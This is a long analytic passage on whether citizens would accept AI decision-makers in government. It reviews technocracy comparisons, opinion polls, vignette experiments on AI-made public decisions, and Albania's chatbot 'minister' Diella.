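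The more influence a rule gave participants, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. This may be weaker support for input legitimacy than it looks, because Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go. The researchers had also asked participants which organisations they expected others to choose, and most expected, correctly, that others would favour organisations they themselves found acceptable.

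The experiment shows that people will pay for a vote as a means to an end, but it does not show that they would do without one. The alternative to voting was a lottery, not an expert who promised to choose well, so the experiment could not test whether participants would have trusted such a promise. The choice was also easy because participants mostly agreed about which charities were acceptable, whereas Greeks and Germans had no such agreement in the euro crisis.

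Someone who values the vote only for its results still has good reason to keep it. A person who hires a builder only to get a sound roof would still be unwise to sign a contract they could never cancel. Arnesen's experiments measured reactions to particular decisions, not to permanently losing all say. Nearly three quarters of Singaporeans rejected that option in 2023.

### Expertise, limited scope and the power to take back control

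Expertise alone does not explain why people accept unelected officials. People welcome experts as advisers and administrators, but on most issues Europeans were no happier to let them take the final decision than to leave it to parliament. The scope of the task has a clearer effect. Experts gained most support on climate change, and Haesevoets and colleagues found that people trusted them more with technical questions than with ideological ones. Central banks benefit from this because most people regard low inflation as a shared and fairly technical aim. Monti, by contrast, had to decide who should retire later and who should pay more tax, choices that Tucker would reserve for elected politicians.

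None of these experiments varied whether elected bodies could remove the experts or take back their powers, so the evidence that this control matters is weaker. It comes from existing institutions, almost all of which are subject to such control. Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate, and Italy's parliament ended both technocratic governments. Citizens may rarely think about these powers while things go well. The powers matter more after a failure, because people can then reject the officials and keep the system, as Huntington argued about elections. Greeks could not remove their creditors in this way, and their trust in the European Union recovered slowly.

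People are probably willing to let experts decide in large part because the experts' task is limited, and the power to take back control probably helps this willingness survive bad results. An AI decision-maker that matched a central banker only in expertise would lack both of these features and have only the third, least important one.

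## Opinion polls on replacing politicians with AI

Citizens can judge central bankers and technocratic prime ministers from experience, but they can only imagine being governed by AI. Polls have still led to headlines saying that large minorities, and once a majority, want AI to replace politicians. If those headlines were right, they would support the fourth step of the argument from results, that acceptance would carry over to AI.

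### IE University's surveys of 2019 and 2021

In January 2019 IE University, a private university in Spain, asked people in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that 25% were in favour. National figures ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. The overall figure looks too low, because no country except Portugal was below 25% and the simple average is 29%. The survey used an online panel of about 320 people per country, so each national figure has a margin of error of more than five points.

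The question did not mention politicians. The university's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), added the comparison, and journalists repeated it. Bischof wrote in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* that a quarter of people wanted AI to make policy "instead of politicians". Some respondents may have pictured only software that forecasts demand for hospital beds while ministers stay in charge.

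Two years later the university put a very different question to people in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they felt about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm that would have access to their data "to maximise your interests". IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reports that 51% of Europeans were in favour, 16% of them strongly. The press release was titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

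This question combines two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving seats to an algorithm. In a September 2020 referendum, about 70% of Italian voters had already backed cutting their parliament by more than a third, with no AI involved, so some of the 59% of Italians who said yes to the survey question may have just wanted fewer politicians. The question also assumes a good result, with the algorithm maximising respondents' interests. No parliament can do that for everyone, because people's interests conflict, and an algorithm with a minority of the seats could lose every vote. Respondents also had no "don't know" option, although several other questions in the same survey offered one.

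The polls therefore don't show that support doubled in two years. Support stayed at 31% in Britain and went from 43% to 44% in the Netherlands, but jumped from 26% to 66% in Spain. Opinion rarely moves so far in one country and not at all in another. The new wording probably appealed most where people most resented their parliaments. The university had also changed its panel.

In China 75% were in favour, compared with 40% in the United States. People who live under a results-based government may be readier to accept an AI one, but Chinese respondents were also keener on machines in general. 56% would rather order food in a cafeteria from a robot than from a person, against 20% of Europeans. Chinese citizens do not choose their national legislators in competitive elections, so they would also be giving up much less than Spaniards. Only 15% of Chinese respondents were strongly in favour, and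 if the university divided its sample evenly, the Chinese results come from about 250 members of an online panel.

### Which 58% trust chatbots

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI, runs online discussions and surveys called Global Dialogues. In 2025 it questioned more than 6,000 people in about 70 countries, roughly 1,000 at a time. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Another of the project's publications, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, says that "the global public consistently reported" this belief, even though most respondents did not share it.

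A second figure, 58%, has circulated more widely, but two sources give incompatible accounts of what it measures. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots *more than* their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in the May 2025 round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

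The share of people who trust chatbots can differ from the share who trust chatbots more than officials. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, at least 30% must trust chatbots but not officials. The share who trust chatbots more could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, because people who trust both or neither may still trust one more than the other. Finding the true share requires comparing each person's two answers.

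The version with two separate totals is very probably right. The organisation says it had people rate chatbots and other actors separately, and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more, AI or politicians?* also gives 58% and 28% as two ratings. The 58% in the index looks like a shortened version of the same result. A count of individual answers in the published dataset could still show that 58% also rated chatbots higher, but none of these summaries reports one. The rating for chatbots alone also depends on the round. The organisation's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% for three rounds combined, and its index gives 55%.

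The poll describes its sample as representative of the world, but a thousand people spread over 70 countries is about 14 per country, and the online format excludes people without internet access. People with internet access are more likely to have used a chatbot and to like it.

### Polls in the United States, Britain and Japan

The highest recent figure for support for giving AI real power comes from a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, held between 31 October and 2 November 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, while 49% were opposed and 10% were unsure. More people were strongly opposed (35%) than strongly in favour (21%).

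The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. Donald Kendal, who directs its work on emerging issues, called the results evidence of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. High figures support that warning, which does not make them wrong, but a better reason for caution is that support barely changed as the proposals became more extreme. Thirty-six per cent would let an AI decide what rights people have, and 35% would let it control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. Some respondents may hold all these views sincerely, but others may agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. The poll also did not include older people for comparison. In IE University's 2021 survey, 40% of American adults of all ages liked the idea of giving seats to an algorithm, so the mentality may be neither new nor confined to the young.

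Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults about AI's abilities rather than its powers. Only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% had little or no trust in it. Just 12% thought AI was better than professionals at writing legislation, and 47% thought it was worse. Only 17% expected it to be better than professionals in ten years.

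In surveys in Britain and Japan, Pickering and colleagues found that people were open to MPs using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions over to it (*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*).

The table sets the main questions side by side, including one on voting from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024).

| Poll | Respondents | Proposal or claim | Agreed |
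|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | 8 European countries | AI makes important decisions about running the country | 25% |
| IE University, 2021 | 9 European countries | Some seats go to an algorithm that maximises your interests | 51% |
| IE University, 2024 | 10 European countries | Would trust an AI app to vote for you | 21% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 | About 70 countries | AI could make better decisions for you than representatives | 37% |
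| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | US likely voters aged 18–39 | AI controls most public policy | 41% |
| YouGov, 2026 | US adults | AI writes legislation better than professionals | 12% |

The samples differ too much for the table to show a trend. But the share of young American voters who would let AI make policy seems much larger than the share of American adults who think it is better at writing laws. Age may explain part of the difference. Some people may also be willing to give power to a system they do not consider especially competent.

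### What people expect when governments use AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has better samples and asks about a more realistic use of AI. Its 2025 trust survey asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts scores of 6 to 10 on a 0-to-10 scale as confident, and gives these averages across countries.

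| Expected outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The first two outcomes concern output legitimacy, and most of the others concern the quality of the process, or throughput. More people were confident that AI would improve results than that it would be fair, open or careful with their data, by seven to eleven percentage points, but fewer than half expected better results. The largest group, 35% of respondents, was confident in none of the six outcomes, while 22% were confident in five or six.

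Many people had no firm opinion. Around a tenth answered "don't know" to each item, and adding those who chose the exact middle of the scale raises the share to as much as a quarter. Answers to one question can also be a poor guide to answers to another. In IE University's 2021 survey, 56% of Estonians liked the idea of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but in the OECD's survey, more than 40% of Estonians expected none of the six benefits from their government's use of AI.

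People also care whether a human supervises the system. In its 2024 survey, IE University asked Europeans whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of decision.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
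| Setting welfare payments | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Granting immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Granting parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

In 2021 the university had asked people to choose whether a human or an AI should decide their own welfare payments, after telling them that AI is often more accurate. About 30% of Europeans chose the AI. When the 2024 survey also offered AI with human supervision, only 12% wanted the decision to be fully automatic. The two surveys covered slightly different countries, but the comparison suggests that many people who choose AI when the only alternative is a human want a human to check it. 86.5% also thought governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these services.

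### Protest, a useful tool or consent

When people agree in a poll that AI would decide better than their representatives, their answers are counted the same way whether or not they consent to be ruled by it. One person might agree because she has just read about a minister who took bribes. Another might agree because a chatbot explains tax forms well, though he ignores it when it is wrong. Only a third, who would pay a higher tax because an AI had set it, even if she thought the tax unfair, is expressing consent to be ruled.

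Dislike of politicians is the usual explanation for these results. Diego Rubio, who directed IE University's research in 2019, and Kendal both favour it. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) finds that only 37% of people have high or moderately high trust in their parliament. In IE University's 2021 survey, Europeans chose ending corruption as the step that would do most to restore their belief in democracy, and put electing a strong leader last.

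The OECD found that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, which complicates the protest explanation. Someone who thinks officials are dishonest has good reason to fear what they would do with a powerful system. But the OECD asked about AI used by the government, and a distrustful citizen might feel differently about AI that replaced it. Pollsters could test the protest explanation by also asking about replacing politicians with experts or with citizens chosen by lot. If every alternative proved about as popular, the support would not be due to anything specific to AI.

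Trusting a chatbot is different from accepting government by AI, because a chatbot's user can ignore its advice, ask again or stop using it. A chatbot that advises one person also doesn't have to weigh anyone else's interests, whereas a legislator who helps tenants may have to do so at landlords' expense. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 55% of respondents trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. The second figure may be more relevant, because somebody would have to build and control an AI that governed. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the organisation concludes that people may accept AI that acts for them, provided human judgement, transparency and a means of redress remain.

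Rasmussen's question comes closest to measuring consent, because lawmakers would lose most of their power in the scenario it describes. But the published description leaves out who would set the system's goals and whether voters could take the power back. It also doesn't mention any decision that would hurt the respondent, though Scharpf argued that legitimacy matters when decisions are unwelcome.

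### Compared with surveys in authoritarian states

Fear is the main source of bias in surveys of support for the Chinese government, but the respondents have lived with that government's decisions for years. Fear also biases answers mainly in one direction, so researchers can estimate its effect with list experiments.

Respondents to most AI polls have little reason to lie, but they form their opinions only when asked. A list experiment would not help, because giving people privacy does not make their opinions more settled. It is also unclear whether the polls overstate or understate support for AI. Protest answers and questions that flatter AI probably raise it, while unfamiliarity may lower it, and people who now say no might come to accept a system that worked well for ten years.

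Despite their faults, the Chinese surveys are therefore better evidence that most people sincerely support their existing government than the AI polls are that anyone would accept government by AI. The AI polls do show that the idea no longer strikes everyone as absurd. Researchers have used randomized experiments, which present each participant with a particular decision, to study how people react when an AI refuses them something.

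## Experiments on how citizens judge decisions made by AI

Most experiments on AI decision-makers use vignettes, short descriptions of a public decision that differ only in who makes it. Researchers randomly assign each participant one version. Because of this, if people accept the AI's decision less readily than an official's, and the gap is too large to be chance, the decision-maker must be the reason.

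This comparison is not enough to support the argument from results, because the argument's fourth step is that an AI would win acceptance by performing well. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which researchers tell participants how well the AI performs or present them with a decision they dislike.

### The same budget from politicians and from AI

In April 2019 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel to read about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of how the money would be divided. One group read that EU politicians set the budget, another that an AI system set it alone, and a third that an AI proposed it and politicians passed it. Participants rated the process and the decision from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the ratings for each AI version differed from those for the politicians-only version.

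| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input: whether citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput: whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Output: whether it would achieve the budget's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Output: whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher than politicians on both measures of output. Their description of the AI favoured it, saying it would use all available data to deliver optimal results. But people thought the AI was less likely than politicians to achieve goals such as protecting the environment, even though the spending was identical. An AI that performed as well as politicians might therefore get less credit, which is a serious problem for an argument based on results.

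Participants were not told who would define "optimal" for the AI, so some may have objected to that gap rather than to the AI itself. The panel consisted of volunteers, 59% of whom had higher education. Many also seem to have missed that politicians had no role in the AI-only version, since the average rating of politicians' role in it was 2.6 out of 5. If participants had understood this better, the penalty for AI might have been larger.

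### AI that assists and AI that replaces

The combination of AI and politicians did about as well as politicians alone, except that it gave citizens less of a say. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, draws the same contrast between AI that supports human decisions and AI that replaces them.

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, surveyed a representative German online panel about three uses of AI: doing administrative work, helping politicians make decisions, and making decisions in their place. Respondents were sceptical overall. Those most committed to liberal democracy, with its competing views and chances to challenge decisions, were less supportive than others, but only of using AI in high-level politics.

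König also examined who would welcome AI. Supporters of rule by experts were no keener than anyone else, which is a reason not to treat the acceptance of central bankers as evidence that people would accept an AI in the same job. Support was higher among people who thought that any method of satisfying the public's wishes would do. They already hold something like the argument from results, so their support shows that the argument appeals to some citizens, but not that good results would persuade the rest. The survey measured attitudes at only one time, so it cannot show which attitude caused the other.

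Haesevoets and co-authors asked how much weight AI should have in a decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the sample would approve of a model in which AI had 25% of the weight and politicians had 75%. This is a very junior role, like having one vote on a committee with three politicians, where the AI could at most force a tie.

The most detailed recent test of AI in an assisting role concerns wind turbines, which Germany wants to build quickly but neighbours often challenge in court. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,205 Germans in summer 2022. Half read that an AI would propose sites using technical data and data on local acceptance. The other half read that a council of citizens would propose them. In both versions, a regional authority would make the final decision.

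Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower than the citizens' council, on a five-point scale, for the say it gave citizens. Their ratings did not clearly differ on the fairness of the process, whether it would achieve its goals, or how much they liked the decision. The gap in citizens' say is unsurprising, because a citizens' council gives citizens an unusually large part in decisions. But although the AI took account of what residents wanted, participants did not regard this as equivalent to taking part.

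People's judgments of the decision were much more closely related to their attitudes to wind power than to who proposed the sites. A difference of one standard deviation in attitudes went with a difference of 0.63 standard deviations in how favourably people judged the decision. The corresponding figure for whether a citizens' council or AI proposed the sites was 0.02. Lünich and colleagues did not assign attitudes at random, so the result for attitudes is a correlation, but it fits the experiments in which Arnesen found that people mainly cared about getting the outcome they wanted.

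Half of the participants in each group also read a quotation from the economics minister that presented energy as a weapon and renewables as a matter of national security. The quotation made no clear difference to how they judged the AI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people will accept unusual decision-makers in an emergency, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already led many Germans to see energy as a security issue.

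*AI in the Public Eye* also found, in an experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants, that participants considered automated assessments of families' needs in child welfare considerably more legitimate when a human took part and when the authority disclosed that it used an algorithm. Civil servants have an interest in keeping humans involved, but the researchers expected ordinary citizens to be even more reluctant to leave such decisions to an algorithm.

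A human in the process can be less of a safeguard than it appears, because a judge who fears blame for ignoring an algorithm's advice may simply follow it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this worry in two experiments on representative American samples, measuring reactions to judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. The public did not assign blame as the worry predicts, but a judge could still defer to the algorithm out of habit or lack of time.

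When AI proposes and a human decides, people can therefore accept the decision about as much as one made by humans alone, at least in their ratings of the process and its results. They accept decisions made by AI alone less. Only Starke and Lünich's experiment compared all three arrangements for a national or European policy decision, but Lünich and colleagues cite several studies of other decisions in which people also preferred AI with a human to AI alone. One exception is a Dutch study they cite, in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-impact areas such as health and justice.

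The exceptions concern particular decisions within a system that elected politicians still control. So even where AI does well, these experiments support delegating tasks to it much more than giving up democratic authorization.

### What efficiency buys

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directly tested whether good performance increases trust. They started from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully monitor. If a tax office gives its work to an AI, nobody may be able to explain how the system reached a decision, a taxpayer may have no effective way to challenge the decision, and the office may be unable to take the work back once its experienced inspectors have retired.

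The three researchers call the danger "failure by success". An efficient system wins trust, so the government uses it more widely. Wider use makes these problems larger and easier to see, and the public eventually turns against the system.

In a 2025 experiment, 1,201 people in Britain, recruited through an online panel, each read three vignettes, about taxes, welfare benefits and the risk assessments that judges use when granting bail. Some vignettes described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing routine tasks with clear benefits, and some of these added a paragraph about one of three problems. After each vignette, participants answered questions about trust in the government and about whether the country was losing control over important decisions.

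| Vignette | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to reverse | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Describing better results increased trust by about a third of a standard deviation, which is the best experimental support for the argument from results. But the same description also increased people's sense of losing control by a quarter of a standard deviation. When the text also mentioned one of the problems, this feeling was almost 0.9 standard deviations stronger than with human officials, and trust fell below its starting point even though the text still described the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less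 AI.

No participants in the experiment read about human officials becoming more efficient, so the extra trust may be a response to faster service, whoever provides it. Participants also didn't read about human officials whose decisions were impossible to understand or challenge, which might have damaged trust just as much. If so, people object to the bad process, and a government could respond with clear explanations and a working appeal system. The loss of control that people felt even when they read only about benefits would be harder to address.

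Wuttke and colleagues asked about trust in the government, which would remain in office and could take credit for choosing a good system. People might not place the same trust in an AI that no elected government oversaw. The experiment also presents benefits and problems together, so it cannot show that success leads to failure over time. People who had received quick tax refunds for ten years might dismiss a warning about dependence, or never hear one.

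Lünich and colleagues describe research on the American tax authority in which people rated AI as more competent but thought human decisions more sincere and benevolent. A better record would strengthen people's already high opinion of the AI's competence, but would not necessarily persuade them that it means well.

### Working for an algorithm and reading about one

Many technologists expect resistance to AI to fade as people get used to systems that work. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in an experiment on an online platform that pays people for short tasks. Just over 1,500 American workers completed the experiment in early 2023. King's College London summarises it in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

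The workers first gave their views on using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food aid and approving visas. They then learned which of two jobs they would get. One paid three dollars and supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture, and the other paid one dollar. Some workers were told that an algorithm had made the choice, and others that a named staff member had. In fact, the jobs were assigned at random, and everyone did the same work of sorting expert comments.

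Having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied with their assignment, and they put in less effort. Several who lost the better job complained that an algorithm could not know them, though workers turned down by a human made much the same complaint. Yet in a second survey several days later, those who had worked for an algorithm were neither more nor less willing to see AI make public decisions, whether the algorithm had given them the better job or refused it.

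The comments the workers sorted did change their views. Some workers read mostly favourable predictions about AI, some read mostly unfavourable ones, and others read about fashion. Compared with those who read about fashion, workers who read mostly favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read mostly unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Sceptics became more favourable to AI after reading favourable comments, so people were not simply picking out comments that matched what they already believed.

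This is some evidence that a reputation for good performance can increase acceptance. Of the workers who read favourable comments, 26% found the one about AI's accuracy the most persuasive, more than chose any other. But the average shift was small, and the information did little to change support for AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole, where support was lowest to begin with.

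If people judge AI in government mostly by what they read, and hardly at all by how it has treated them, whoever publishes its results has great influence over public support for it. Xiang and Neo found something similar when they showed Chinese participants official claims about growth and air quality. But an eight-minute job is a mild experience, and a family that lost its benefits because of an algorithm's decision would probably draw conclusions from that about the use of AI in government.

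### Preferring AI to the other party

An AI may also gain support because people dislike the human alternative. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully connect Powell with either party.

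Participants were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as an opponent raised support for AI by over 45%. This estimate applies only to people whose view of him the message changed. In a made-up example, if a message raises average support by 3 points but changes how only one person in ten sees Powell, the effect on those people is 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30 points. The calculation assumes that the message affects support only by changing which side people think Powell is on. If the message also made some people doubt his competence, the estimate would be too high.

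The researchers attribute this support to an AI looking less partisan than an opponent, although people would still prefer someone from their own side. Such support is a poor foundation for lasting rule. A Republican might want the AI while Democrats hold power and a human once Republicans win, and a Democrat might do the reverse. An AI that governed permanently would need the consent of both at once. It might also stop seeming neutral if a president could appoint the people who set its goals.

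### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Scharpf points out that legitimacy matters when decisions are unwelcome. A strict test would therefore show participants evidence they believe that an AI makes better decisions than humans, then give them a decision that leaves them worse off. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

| Experiment | Evidence that the AI performs well | Cost to the participant | Who decides |
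|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | A promise of optimal results | None | AI alone, in one version |
| Wuttke and colleagues | A description of its benefits | None | AI, for routine government tasks |
| Margalit and Raviv | General comments about AI, after the decision | A two-dollar bonus, for some | An algorithm, for half the workers |
| Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions* | None | A policy they opposed | A majority vote |

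Fulay and colleagues studied losers' consent, people's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate when they do not get their way. They asked 181 online workers about contested proposals on the minimum wage, on considering race and gender in hiring, and on favouring domestic over foreign workers. Everyone then learned of decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some participants had first spoken to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some could also explore a display of other people's positions, with recordings of those people describing the experiences behind their views.

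People who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though they had lost. The AI had collected and arranged the testimony but had not made the decision, so the experiment suggests that AI can help people accept losing to other citizens, which is very different from accepting a loss to an AI. The study was small, and hearing opposing views did not consistently make participants more willing to talk to the people who held them.

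IE University's 2021 poll question about welfare payments also came close to the demanding test, because respondents were told that AI is often more accurate. But they were choosing before any claim was decided, when each could hope that accuracy would work in their favour, unlike someone whose claim an accurate system has just rejected.

A better experiment could use real applications for a small grant. Suppose researchers turn down 1,500 applicants, split into three equal groups. The first group learns that an official decided and that officials get 10% of cases wrong. The second learns that an AI with the same error rate decided, and the third that an AI with a 4% error rate decided. To use invented figures again, suppose 60% of the first group accept the refusal, compared with 45% of the second and 52% of the third. At equal accuracy, using an AI would then lower acceptance by 15 points,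 and the AI's lower error rate would restore 7 of those points.

In its strict form, the fourth step of the argument from results is true only if that 15-point penalty is close to zero. A defender could make a weaker claim, that people might accept an AI's decisions as readily as a human's if the AI performed much better. The researchers could test this by lowering the AI's error rate further. They would also have to check that the applicants believed the error rates, since people who have just lost money have a reason to doubt them.

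Existing evidence does not make it easy to predict whether people would forgive an AI's occasional error more readily than an official's, or abandon the system after its first error. Lünich and colleagues cite one study in which human mistakes damaged legitimacy more than algorithmic mistakes did, and another in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after it made a poor choice.

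### Minutes of reading and years of government

Participants in these experiments spent only minutes with their AI decision-maker. Wuttke and colleagues kept each vignette on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and their whole survey took about six and a half minutes. Repeated contact with a system could change people's reactions in either direction. They might come to rely on it and stop thinking about it, as they do with the software that routes their phone calls. Or they might collect grievances, compare them with their neighbours' and read about a scandal, none of which can happen during a short survey.

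Real failures have provoked much stronger reactions than a vignette can. After a public outcry in 2020, the British government withdrew exam grades that an algorithm had helped set. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 because authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a biased algorithm. In both countries, people could direct their anger at politicians who needed their votes.

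The experiments are also going out of date quickly. Starke and Lünich's participants, and those in the wind-power study, answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only 15% of Margalit and Raviv's workers were familiar with it a few months later. Someone who now uses AI every day may judge it differently, but greater familiarity has not always brought greater acceptance. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from before and after the boom on seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and the release of prisoners. Acceptance of AI decisions fell while the technology was improving. Many other things changed between the two surveys, so the decline cannot be attributed to experience with AI alone, but acceptance would have risen if better performance reliably produced it.

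A city could learn more by randomly assigning permit applications to an AI or to officials and following the applicants for several years. It could record how often they appealed, whether they obeyed refusals, and whether their views changed after the AI made a serious mistake. The city would still be measuring acceptance of an AI that an elected council could switch off.

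## Albania's AI minister and AI candidates for office

In September 2025 the Albanian government gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would award public contracts without corruption. More than a year later, there is no public evidence that Diella has awarded any. If it had awarded contracts well, and the losing companies had accepted its decisions, Albania would have provided the first direct evidence for the fourth step of the argument from results, because participants in experiments react to decisions that researchers have invented.

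### From online assistant to minister

Albania offers about 95% of its government services through an online portal called e-Albania. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) added an AI assistant to the portal in late December 2023, according to Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). AKSHI built the assistant with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2025 it introduced a version with a voice, a woman's face and the name Diella, which means "sun". From April, people could ask for a digitally sealed document, such as a marriage certificate, and receive it within seconds.

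Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* cites government figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 sealed documents by September 2025. Many Albanians evidently found the assistant useful. But a certificate only copies what a state register already contains, so issuing one takes almost no judgement. Asking a chatbot for a certificate is also very different from accepting its refusal of a contract.

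Prime Minister Edi Rama won a fourth term in May 2025 and presented his new cabinet on 11 September. He wanted Diella, the AI minister, to handle public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. Corruption in procurement is one of the main obstacles to Albania's plan to join the European Union by 2030. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reports that Rama promised Diella would award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption".

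The legal documents were more modest. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Both decrees made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

On 18 September the government played parliament a recorded speech by Diella's avatar. The script had the avatar say that critics had hurt it by calling it unconstitutional, and that it had no ambitions or personal interests. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted at Rama, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Parliament approved the cabinet the same day.

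### The actor's lawsuit and the investigation of AKSHI

Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who had agreed to their use for the e-Albania assistant. In February 2026 Bisha confirmed that she was suing the government, AKSHI and Rama, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). She argues that her contract did not cover a political role, and she asked the court to suspend the virtual minister until it had ruled. The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless but welcomed the chance to settle it in court. The case is about Bisha's rights over her image, so a victory for her would not decide whether an AI may hold office.

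The investigation of AKSHI bears more directly on Rama's promise. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for public contracts in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. IntelliNews reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone, so the allegations remain unproven.

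Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports no sign so far that anyone used the platform itself to commit irregularities. Still, the investigation exposes a weakness in using an AI official with no personal interests to fight corruption, because the people who choose its data, write its instructions and install its updates can still take bribes.

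### What Diella has decided

Kaso described a much narrower job than Rama did. In his account, Diella would suggest the terms of a contract, the criteria bidders must meet and a maximum price. A human would decide whether to accept each suggestion and remain responsible for it. A system used this way only advises the official who makes the decision.

Diella does not yet appear to have even this limited role. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. DW describes Diella as still a chatbot and quotes the IT expert Besmir Semanaj, who sees no public evidence that it makes decisions autonomously. In the Media and Information Agency's undated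 announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister sets a target of autumn of the following year for bringing AI into procurement.

There are therefore no published results to compare with the promise of clean tenders. Diella nevertheless won an award for forward-looking government innovation at a summit in Dubai in February 2026, from a field of more than 1,500 entries. Margalit and Raviv's experiment suggests that such publicity may affect public support more than people's own experience with an algorithm does.

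Measuring the results will be difficult even if Diella begins to evaluate tenders. Suppose officials want a friend's company to build a road. They could require every bidder to have dug two tunnels in the past five years, knowing that only the friend's company has. An AI that scored the bids with perfect accuracy would then choose that company.

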